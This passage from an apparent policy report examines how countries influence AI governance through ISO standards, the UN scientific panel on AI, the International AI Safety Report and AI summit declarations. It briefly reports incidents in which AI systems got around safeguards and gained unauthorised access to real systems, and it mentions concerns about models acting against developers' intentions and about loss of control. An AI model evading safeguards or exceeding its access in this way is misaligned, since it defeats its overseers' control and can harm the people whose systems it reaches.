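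Influence doesn't always require a vote or a national post. The OECD, a partner organisation without a vote, proposed a project on terms for AI in healthcare, with one of its staff as the nominated editor, and SC 42 added the project to its programme. Counts of national posts would not include this traceable change in the committee's work.

To trace a country's wording into a published standard, a researcher would start with the standard's first outline. SC 42's resolutions give the number of each proposal form and outline, so the documents are easy to identify, but ISO requires a user account to read its working documents. Outsiders mostly have to rely on editors' names and on interviews, such as those by Roberts and Ziosi. The resolutions show which countries objected to a project, but seldom why, or whether the editor later changed the text to satisfy them.

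Singapore may soon provide a clearer case. It has led all three of the Network's joint tests, but none of SC 42's convenors in 2025 or the editors reappointed in 2024 came from Singapore. In April 2026, while hosting the plenary, it proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red-teaming. Seven months earlier, SC 42's business plan had listed that number for a different subject, testing systems that keep learning after release, and placed that work at least five years away. Singapore published its testing guides before it made the proposal, so anyone will be able to compare them with the standard if it is completed.

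## What changes when a country is represented by individual experts?

The experts who draft standards in SC 42 serve in a personal capacity, but their national bodies nominate them and vote on the finished text. The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write their own assessments, and governments do not approve the text. Independent researchers also write the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), the other large international assessment of advanced AI, but governments nominate people to comment on the drafts.

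### How the UN chose forty people

An open call in autumn 2025 drew over 2,600 applicants from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them. Candidates were selected first for expertise and then for a balance of disciplines, regions, genders and levels of development, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No nationality was guaranteed a place or could have more than two members. The 40 come from 37 countries, so more than a hundred countries with applicants have no member on the panel.

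The General Assembly appointed the panel's members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. At the same meeting, it filled two posts on another UN body without a vote, but the US requested a recorded vote on the panel. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The US also objected that the selection was not transparent, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The vote was 117 states in favour and two against (the US and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

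The remaining 72 of the 193 member states, or 37%, took no recorded position. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a nuclear specialist who has worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and interprets such absences as quiet dissatisfaction. A shortage of staff is at least as likely an explanation. A mission with three or four diplomats can't cover every UN meeting, and this vote was easy to skip because its outcome was hardly in doubt. Other states may have lost their vote by falling two years behind with their UN contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to avoid this.

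If staffing is the main reason, the vote shows an advantage of individual representation. A country whose mission is too small to follow a negotiation can still have a citizen on the resulting panel.

However, governments didn't treat the members purely as private individuals. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

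### Where the members work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the nationality of each of the 40 members and, in most cases, their employer. The table adds whether each member's country has a safety institute or a comparable centre.

| Country of nationality | Countries | Members | Work there | Work only abroad | Both, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an institute or comparable centre | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
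| EU state without its own institute | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other countries, none of them in the Network | 19 | 19 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 40 | 21 | 11 | 8 |

The first row includes Germany, which decided to create its institute four months after the appointments. The fourth may include countries with new or little-known institutes. Even so, the UN panel covers many more countries than the Network. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Pakistan and Uganda take no part in the joint tests, but each has a citizen on the panel. Kenya is the only country in the Network without a citizen on the panel. None of the 40 entries lists a safety institute as an employer.

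None of the 12 members from countries with institutes works only abroad, compared with 11 of the 26 in the second and fourth rows. This probably has more to do with national wealth than with the institutes, since most institutes are two years old or less and the members are senior academics and executives.

Five of the 11 members who work only abroad are in the US. They are nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. With the two American members, that makes seven people with posts in the US. *Diversity of Thought and Experience* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026), which drew on other public information about the members, counted nine in the US and four in the UK. By the same count, Africa's representation falls from eight members to three. Counting by who owns the employer shifts the balance further towards the US. At least ten members, a quarter of the panel, work for American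 universities or companies, including a French member at Google DeepMind in Paris and an Ethiopian who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

Envoy concludes that inclusion on the panel works mainly through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity". The essay compares this with the IAEA, where the author met senior officials from developing countries that had few nuclear scientists at home. A talented student leaves for a foreign university, stays abroad because there is little funding or equipment at home, and years later appears on a UN list as a representative of their home country. The country then seems to be represented, although its universities and ministries have gained nothing.

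The table supports the argument in part. At least five of the eight African members work outside their own country, and only two clearly work in it. The essay also says that more than two-thirds of the panel come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. The share is closer to half going by the nationalities the UN lists, but the list doesn't record second nationalities. Finland, Italy and Belgium also have members who work only abroad, so a member working abroad doesn't show that their country lacks universities.

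Kherroubi Garcia accepts that Africa loses people in this way but doesn't think the panel only loses from it. A Senegalese or Iranian scientist who moves to America is still Senegalese or Iranian, and someone who has worked in two research systems may notice things that colleagues in either would miss. Some also keep building institutions at home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Mobility can therefore give the panel a wider view of the world even if it does little for the countries that people left. It is less clear whether those countries gain any influence, because their governments may not know what their citizens are working on.

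### Governments nominate, the Chair decides

The Safety Report gives governments a smaller formal role than its list of nominees suggests. The countries at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared scientific assessment, and the UK, as host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

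The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the first edition. The Chair chooses the writers and has the final decision on the report's scope, content and wording. Governments nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which reads drafts and is supposed to meet at least twice per edition. Its powers differ from those of the UN panel in almost every respect:

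| | UN panel | Safety Report writers | Safety Report advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | Secretary-General and General Assembly | The Chair | 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Role in the text | Decide it | Draft it | Comment on it |
| If they disagree | No published procedure by July 2026 | The Chair decides | They can ask for a footnote or an appendix |
| Term | Three years | One edition | Reviewed after each summit |

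Many of the nominees are officials. The UK government's July 2025 list names people for 28 of the 30 countries, and at least 15 of the 28 worked for a ministry or government agency. Singapore nominated a senior official from its media and technology regulator, and Kenya nominated a deputy director from its ICT ministry. Japan instead chose Sony's chief technology officer. The US nominated a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, but it was no longer among the 29 countries with a nominee when the second edition came out.

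The writers come from a much smaller part of the world. About two-thirds of the 33 who worked on the second edition under Bengio gave affiliations in the US or the UK, and none gave one in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The 24 senior advisers, whom the Chair also appoints, were slightly more varied, with two at Latin American universities and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Governments from every region could comment on the draft, but researchers from a few countries had written it. Büthe and Mattli found that influence depends on getting involved early, which suggests that the writers were better placed to influence the report than the governments were.

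The US had no nominee on the advisory panel, yet about a third of the writers worked in the country. Similarly, two Americans sit on the UN panel that their government voted against. A country with many strong researchers can stay out of a process officially and still contribute much of its content, but few middle powers could do this.

The secretariat is the most institutional part of the arrangement. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts it, and the Crown owns the report's copyright. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a permanent international home for it. For the second edition, nine of its 14 staff came from the institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint, collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates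 the resulting edits.

This gives the British institute early knowledge of what every government dislikes in a draft, and some influence over which comments receive attention. It isn't publicly known whether the institute has used this position to change a finding. The UK's clearest influence came earlier, when it set up the report, chose its Chair and provided staff to keep it going. Only a government with money and a suitable office could have done that so quickly.

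### Officials and professors

The two panels make it possible to check some of the expected advantages of institutional representation against actual cases.

One change is in continuity. According to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025*, Bronwyn Fox represented Australia on the advisory panel for the first edition. The seat was vacant in early July 2025, and the government's page on the next edition, *International AI safety report 2026*, names Liming Zhu of the public research agency CSIRO. Australia could replace its representative, but it had nobody in place as the planning phase for the second edition was ending, so a government seat provides continuity only if it is filled promptly. A country can't send a replacement to the UN panel, and the terms of all 40 members end on the same day in February 2029. But an individual can also provide continuity, as Bengio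 has led the Safety Report since it began, longer than many of the officials have been involved.

Australia also shows that one institution can supply people for both forms of representation. Qinghua Lu, the Australian on the UN panel, is a research director at CSIRO, as is Zhu. The agency had already provided researchers for the Network's joint tests. Lu doesn't speak for CSIRO on the panel, but she can consult colleagues who know the other two processes. A professor without such colleagues would have to learn about those processes alone.

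A mandate matters little on either panel. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues, and the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations for a delegate to accept or refuse. Officials used to negotiating for a ministry may find that they have no more authority over the text than an academic from Chile. Their mandate becomes useful only later, when a government decides how to respond to the findings.

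Both panels summarise published research and don't test models themselves, so their members depend on what companies, institutes and universities choose to release. The Safety Report has somewhat closer links to people with access to the models, because its secretariat is based in an institute that tests models before release, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed its draft. The writers didn't necessarily see confidential results, though. On the UN panel, the members from Google DeepMind and Meta probably know more about frontier models than any of their colleagues, but that knowledge comes from their employers and they presumably can't share most of it. Having a citizen who works for a developer doesn't give France or Germany access to its models.

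Individual experts should be freer to disagree because they don't answer to a minister, but government nominees have a clearer written right to do so. Under the 2024 rules, a nominee who still objects to the near-final draft can ask for the objection to appear in the report. The first UN assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify who disagreed with what. Still, officials may hesitate to use their right because a recorded objection might look like a diplomatic protest. A scientist risks less by dissenting, at least if the dispute doesn't involve his or her employer.

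The two kinds of representative differ most in what they can bring back to their own countries. The nominees are explicitly required to promote the Safety Report at home, and many work in the ministries that would act on it. In July 2025, Nigeria's nominee was a technical adviser to the minister responsible for the digital economy. The Nigerian on the UN panel, Rita Orji, holds a Canada Research Chair at Dalhousie University. Orji may well have the greater scientific reputation, but the adviser is much closer to the people writing Nigeria's rules for AI companies. Ideally, Nigeria would put the two in touch.

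India has come close to relying on a single expert. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was the government's nominee for the Safety Report and now serves on the UN panel in a personal capacity. One person can provide both expertise and a link to the government, but India would lose both if he left.

State institutions can also support experts from other countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre runs a research programme on AI for development with the British foreign ministry, and three of the programme's research partners sit on the UN panel. Canada and the UK therefore have working relationships with panel members who are not their nationals. This reach depends on having a public research funder, and it falls far short of control over what those members write.

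### Whose priorities reach the text

A panel can include people from all over the world and still spend its time on the concerns of a few countries. Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that this is the usual pattern in AI governance. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically and socially marginalised.

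Okolo and Raji trace the problem to schools, internet access and computing, which needs a lot of electricity. Only 27% of people in low-income countries are online. Universities there have few specialists and little computing power, and many of the best researchers leave. An estimated 42% of top-tier AI talent works abroad. Countries with few researchers produce few of the papers, models and technical proposals that international rules are based on. They then adopt rules that others wrote for different conditions, often without the staff to enforce them. Okolo and Raji don't think inviting Global Majority countries to a meeting or letting them sign a finished text solves this. They want these countries to help start and lead governance efforts.

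The African Union's 2024 AI strategy and the EU's AI Act reflect different priorities. The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do, while the African strategy sorts risks by type. One of its four types is environmental risk, including electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of water. Another is risk to African values, such as the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

The Safety Report offers a partial test of their argument. Its first edition covered environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright. The second dropped them as separate subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly because the UN panel would cover the broader concerns. Although Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had nominees among the advisers, two subjects important to African governments became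 less prominent. It isn't known whether the three nominees objected or agreed that the UN panel should take over the work. A short report on fewer risks may be more useful to everyone, including African officials.

The UN panel did take up those concerns. Three of the eight main findings in its preliminary report deal with unequal resources, unequal capacity to influence AI development, and the conditions a country needs before AI becomes useful. One of the report's seven thematic chapters includes environmental effects. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, written before the report appeared, Danish (2026) asked the panel to study the economic impact of AI on developing countries, their access to its benefits, and the confusing number of forums that discuss it. The panel's executive summary touches on each of these but doesn't discuss another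 of his questions, how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data.

It is unclear whether the members from developing countries were responsible for this. The Assembly had already told the panel to consider capacity-building, and China and Iran repeated the point on the day of the appointments, so the same chapters might have appeared with different members. Okolo and Raji's evidence has a similar weakness, because they mostly count who signed, hosted or joined something and seldom trace what became of a proposal. Their chapter also predates the panel's appointment.

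Okolo helped write the interim edition of the Safety Report in 2024, so she knows from experience that an individual can take part. She still considers the system unequal, which is consistent with the view that a few successful individuals don't make up for weak institutions.

### What one eminent scientist can do

An individual with a great reputation can have more influence than a small government agency. Bengio has won the Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, and the United Nations calls him the world's most cited computer scientist. Since March 2026, he has co-chaired the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He also chairs the Safety Report, and its 2024 rules let him overrule the nominees of 30 governments on its wording. No safety institute has comparable power over a text that so many countries use. Canada's own institute has written a useful paper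 for the Network but has led none of the Network's joint tests.

One phrase suggests how experts like Bengio carry ideas between institutions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. Five months later, the UN panel's executive summary used the same phrase, but it warned only that evidence may come too late, not that policymakers may act too soon. Shared wording can reveal influence, and the timing here is consistent with that. But Bengio may not have introduced the phrase himself, since at least three other members of the UN panel had also advised on or helped write an edition of the Safety Report, and anyone could have read it.

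This may not count as Canadian influence, because Bengio doesn't represent Canada on either panel and the Canadian government can't instruct him to promote its policies. Canada does benefit indirectly. Part of the Safety Report's secretariat works in Montreal, which gives local researchers experience of international work and contact with officials from dozens of countries. If the Montreal office kept its role after Bengio stepped down, that would suggest Canada had turned one person's reputation into lasting capacity. The work might instead move to the next Chair's country, which would suggest that Canada's role had depended mostly on his reputation.

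### The argument over independence

Governments are more likely to believe an unwelcome finding if it comes from scientists who take no orders from another government. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel, the EU called on the members to uphold the panel's independence, which the EU considered "essential to its legitimacy", and the UK asked them to publish their procedures. The forty individual experts published their preliminary report within four months of their first meeting, whereas a panel of government delegates might have spent its first year negotiating over findings that would embarrass some governments.

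Some governments wanted the panel to be less independent. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and procedure and to have a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions make sense given each side's strengths. Developing countries have many votes in the UN but fewer famous AI researchers, so a panel chosen for individual distinction and shielded from governments removes their main advantage.

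The alternative is to give governments a formal role, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does in assessing climate science for the UN. Scientists write its reports, but governments help decide the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Member states also set the rules on conflicts of interest and the roles of experts. A ministry with climate specialists can therefore affect the work at several stages, while one without them has the same formal rights but can contribute less. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, during which AI capabilities would change several times over. Oweke also reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politically divisive.

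The AI panel avoids these delays, but it had to invent its own rules. The founding resolution left them vague because governments couldn't agree. A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report didn't show how the panel secured its independence from companies or states. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating the panel, so the criticism came from people who wanted it to succeed.

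Money and outside interests were among their main concerns. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, had supported the panel, but the report gave no amounts or conditions. The United Nations says members must disclose any interests that could cause a conflict, but the report contained no individual declarations, so outsiders couldn't check them. This matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The European Commission says its own scientific panel on AI, whose members also serve in a personal capacity, has published their declarations of interest.

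The critics also thought the report relied too heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though it warned that developers often assess their own systems. This is partly a problem of access, because a panel without tests of its own has to use published evidence, and companies produce a lot of it. The panel could still explain how much weight it gives each source. Tucker and colleagues wanted it to publish its methods, including how it handles disagreement, and to present competing scientific views side by side.

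The critics were less convincing on the choice of subjects. They think the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research of some of the most prominent members. That may be true of Bengio. But two of the eight main findings, on the loss of a shared reality and on human rights, including children's, match the specialities of Ressa and the British member, Sonia Livingstone. The panel's composition may well have affected the report, though apparently not only by steering it towards frontier AI and catastrophic risk. The critics are right that readers can't judge this properly until the panel explains how it chose its topics.

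The panel has at least formal protection from interference by states. The United Nations says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so there is no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line negotiation. Governments may still have some influence through the secretariat. Oweke reports that member states didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The office coordinates it anyway, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work.

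They also propose replacing national donations with a common fund, so that nobody can link a government's money to a particular result. Middle powers would lose a visible role as donors. Germany, Japan and Spain can't direct what the panel writes, and their citizens on it speak only for themselves, but funding the panel gives these countries a visible part in it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), so it has some months to settle its rules before governments have a full assessment to argue about.

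## Do countries with institutes get more out of AI summits and UN talks?

The two scientific panels describe risks, and governments decide what to do about them, partly at summits and UN meetings. A country doesn't need an institute to take part, since its head of government can sign a declaration even if the government employs no one who tests AI models. But an institute could affect what the country gets out of a meeting beyond being listed as a signatory.

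The table covers the main outcomes since 2023. The last column lists signatories that had opened or announced a national safety institute by the time they signed. It leaves out the EU's AI Office and Kenya's comparable body.

| Outcome | Host or lead | Governments that signed | Notable absentees | Signatories with an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | UK and US, both new that month |
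| Seoul leaders' declaration and statement of intent, May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | 10 countries and the EU | China | Canada, Japan, Singapore, UK, US |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France, with India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | UK, US | Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | 89 names | Neither the US nor China | At least Canada, India and the US |
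| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | UN | None (163 delegations attended) | No text to sign | Not applicable |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission, then 21 countries | China, France, India, Japan, UK, US | Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | 6 countries, then 9 | China, Germany, India, US | Canada and France, then also Japan and the UK |

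The number of signatures is a poor guide to a text's importance. The New Delhi declaration has the most, and nearly everything in it is voluntary. The September appeal calls for mandatory testing, but neither the US nor China signed it.

Having an institute also doesn't reliably predict whether a country will sign. In February 2025, the UK and the US, which had announced the first two institutes, did not sign. Five of the six absentees from the September appeal also had an institute or, in the US case, its renamed successor.

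### What governments promised

At Bletchley, governments including those of the US and China agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and promised to support international research on their safety. The UK then commissioned the Safety Report. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU went further and said they intended to develop safety institutes and link them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a looser text the next day, but China signed neither text. The Network held its first meeting six months later.

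By the Paris summit in February 2025, safety was no longer the main subject. The leaders' declaration, "Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet", concentrated on inclusive governance in the public interest, according to a summary by the Prime Minister of Canada. It mostly discussed safety by referring to earlier work. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit, none of which is mainly about the safety of frontier models.

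The summit series had spread widely enough that the declaration's signatories included Cambodia, Djibouti, Uruguay and the Vatican (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025). But The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that a British government spokesperson said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

The meetings in New Delhi and Geneva drew still more governments but produced even less that anyone could check. In Geneva, two co-chairs summarised the discussion, and no government had to accept their wording. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests one reason a negotiated text would have been difficult.

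In September 2026, a group of governments made much more specific demands. The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, head the signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They published the appeal on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. It begins with recent incidents in which AI systems got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and then calls for three things:

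- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

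Eleven of the first 20 signatories are in Europe, not counting Türkiye. Kenya and South Africa signed, but no Latin American country did. A twenty-first country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the US did not sign.

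The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI, and all four civil-society groups.

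The companies that develop frontier models promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to keep a way to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for testing methods and results. The Paris Call is less than four weeks old, so it is too early to expect the repository to exist.

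Critics of both texts object that nothing enforces them. The Norwegian computer scientist Morten Goodwin said the September appeal had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). The French group CeSIA said the Paris Call could not be enforced, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, but it applies to every text in the table, so it is more useful to compare the texts by whether they led governments to act.

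### Signing without an institute

Of the first six countries to sign the Paris Call, only Canada and France had an institute. All but France had signed the Nordic appeal seven weeks earlier, in September. Support for the Nordic appeal was thus a better guide to a country's early support for the Paris Call than whether it had an institute.

Comparing countries of similar wealth leads to the same conclusion. Four of the five Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway) were on the list of 21 September, though none of the five belongs to the Network in its own right. Of the nine countries that have opened or announced institutes, leaving out the US and Kenya, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore were on it. Alliances explain this better than institutes do, because Nordic governments work together closely and Norway and Finland led the appeal.

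Keeping the promises is harder without an institute. A government that doesn't evaluate models has no findings to publish and little to put in a shared repository. Finland and the Netherlands could ask the EU's AI Office for help, although the EU is not on either list of signatories. Bahrain and Sierra Leone would probably use results from elsewhere. They could still benefit, because a public repository would give their regulators test results they couldn't produce or buy.

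The September appeal seems to take this into account. Its demand that all regions have access to "trusted evaluation" is most useful to countries that can't do their own, and at least three-quarters of the first 20 signatories had no national institute. Countries with institutes may not share their results, however, because they depend on the goodwill of developers who may not want them to.

### Countries that signed first and built later

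Germany signed the Seoul statement of intent in May 2024, before it had an institute, and decided to create one in June 2026. A count of signatories with institutes at the time of the Seoul summit would have excluded Germany, although the statement was partly a promise to create one.

Other signatories did the same. Five of the ten countries in Seoul had neither opened nor announced an institute at the time. Four of those five now have their own, and Italy does not. By comparison, of the 17 countries that signed only the ministers' looser text, India has opened an institute and Kenya has joined the Network, but most have done neither.

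The large difference between four out of five and roughly two out of 17 is what one would expect if summits create capacity. But those ten countries were a select group to begin with. Most belonged to the G7, all could afford an institute, and some had probably decided to build one before their leaders promised to.

Canada had already decided to create an institute before the Seoul summit. It announced the institute in April 2024, a month before the summit, and opened it in November. The first summit, at Bletchley, may still have had some effect. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced closer cooperation between the two countries' safety institutes and described it as building on the Bletchley Declaration.

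Germany's delay also weakens the case that the Seoul summit was the main cause. Two years after its promise, Germany still had no institute, and the government decided to create one only after the German debate about Claude Mythos. More plausibly, the summit gave the government a model to copy once it wanted to act, and foreign partners who already knew what such an institute was for.

Every country that has hosted one of these summits has also founded an institute around the same time. The UK announced its institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit. South Korea opened one six months after the Seoul summit, France a month before Paris, and India about a year before New Delhi. A government preparing to receive foreign leaders has an obvious reason to show that it takes the subject seriously. But the timing makes it hard to separate the effects of hosting from those of having an institute.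 Switzerland will be the next test of this pattern when it hosts in 2027.

### What a host gains, and for how long

Hosts have the most control over the agenda. The UK made the safety of frontier models the subject of an international summit, when it could have chosen jobs or copyright. South Korea kept safety and added innovation and inclusion. France moved the emphasis to the public interest and sustainability, and India moved it to AI's impact on development.

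This kind of influence fades quickly. Fifteen months after Bletchley, the UK had so little control over the summit series that it refused to sign the Paris statement. By then it had one of the most capable institutes in the world, but the institute evidently couldn't keep safety at the top of another host's agenda.

France is an even better test because it has hosted twice, both times with Macron as president. The February 2025 statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. The November 2026 text is about dangerous misuse, models that act against their developers' intentions and the loss of human control, and contains nothing on the environmental effects of AI. France had an institute throughout, so the institute can't explain the change. The incidents of summer 2026 are a likelier cause, together with the wider political alarm that had already produced the Nordic appeal.

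The Paris Call lists earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation: the Hiroshima process, which Japan started as chair of the G7, the commitments companies made in Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council meeting and the September appeal. The list leaves out France's own 2025 summit and the one in New Delhi. It isn't meant to be complete, but it suggests which earlier work the drafters found useful. South Korea's summit still influenced an official text two and a half years later, after two hosts had changed the theme, because it had produced specific commitments that later governments could build on.

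A country can also set an agenda in a smaller group. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and has announced that frontier AI safety will be its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Officials from neighbouring countries will have to discuss the subject during that year. Chairing the group costs far less than hosting a world summit, and Norway didn't need an institute to get the role. However, without technical staff of its own, Norway may struggle to turn a year of meetings into a shared test or standard.

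### Whose wording survived

Getting words into another country's text is harder than choosing the agenda, and it is better evidence of influence. Norway and Finland have the clearest case. The Paris Call names their appeal, and four of the demands in it reappear in some form, though mostly weaker:

| September appeal | Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators | Developers support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
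| Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Signatories see value in stronger reporting and in sharing timely information about serious incidents |
| Access to trusted evaluation in all regions | The Network can make methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions |
| A possible UN institution for standards and verification | Signatories will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |

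The idea of a new UN institution almost disappeared. Companies signed the Paris Call and not the appeal, so the wording may have been weakened to win their support. The Paris Call is still fairly strong on national rules. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and independent evaluation to check it. The demands that were weakened least are therefore those that don't require governments to give power to an international body.

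The shared ideas are weak evidence that the appeal influenced the new text, since Bengio, the companies and several institutes had all called for independent evaluation before September. The explicit reference to the appeal and the overlap in signatories are stronger evidence. Norway and Finland were in a position to insist that the new text acknowledge their earlier appeal.

A one-word difference between the copies suggests that drafting continued until the last moment. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want rapid results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The copies from the Élysée and Government.nl add "verification". The Canadian copy lists fewer governments, so it is probably the earlier version. Verification was also in the September appeal, so one of the five countries that signed both texts may have requested the addition. But a late signatory such as the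 UK or Japan could just as well have requested it, or the French hosts could have corrected an omission. A researcher would have to ask the people who were there to find out.

The declaration also names the Network, although only two of the first six signatories, Canada and France, belong to it, and France had the advantage of hosting. The reference directs future work on comparable testing towards a body that countries can take part in only if they have an institute or similar office. Norway and Finland may have influenced the declaration, but the UK, Singapore and other members of the Network are better placed to influence how it is carried out.

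Without published drafts, it's much harder to tell whose wording survived in the New Delhi and Geneva texts. Countries that sent technical staff may well have influenced them, but so may countries that sent good diplomats. Diplomats may even have the advantage in broad political declarations, where negotiators argue mainly over emphasis.

### Bodies that outlast the meeting

Institutional capacity matters most when a country wants something to continue after a summit ends. The two clearest examples are the Safety Report, which came out of Bletchley, and the Network, which came out of Seoul. Both continued after the summit theme changed in Paris. The Network completed two joint tests in 2025, and the second edition of the Safety Report appeared in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

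The Safety Report and the Network, both of which the UK helped to start, survived largely because their work never depended on the next summit host. The UK's institute provides the Report's secretariat and now coordinates the Network. Its staff could keep testing models and editing drafts while France and India planned summits on other topics. The UK lost control of the agenda within 15 months but kept a central position in both bodies. It has gained more from the summits than any other middle power, and it could not have done so without an institute to carry out this work.

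South Korea gained less of its own from hosting a summit. The summit produced the statement that led to the Network, but the US organised the Network's first meeting and the UK became its coordinator. South Korea's institute opened in the same month as that meeting, so it was probably too new to lead. A host with an established institute might have kept more of that work. Still, South Korea has had a full team in both of the large joint tests, which is more than a declaration alone would have given it.

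France may now get a second chance. If it provides the staff and computing power for the public repository promised in the Paris Call, it will have something that the next host can't simply replace. The Call doesn't assign this work to anyone. France's institute is the obvious candidate, though the Network could also do it. Other meetings have produced good plans that nobody was responsible for carrying out, and a repository without paid staff would soon fill up with unchecked results.

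A country without an institute can start a lasting body if another organisation runs it. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue are the best examples, because the UN provides their staff and member states of any size can help create them. But the General Assembly can change or close them, and a small country has only one of its 193 votes. The September appeal follows this approach by asking the UN's members to explore a new institution. Norway and Finland have enough diplomatic experience to keep the proposal under discussion for several years, but the institution could not verify much without the support of the US and China.

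### Are summits the place to make rules?

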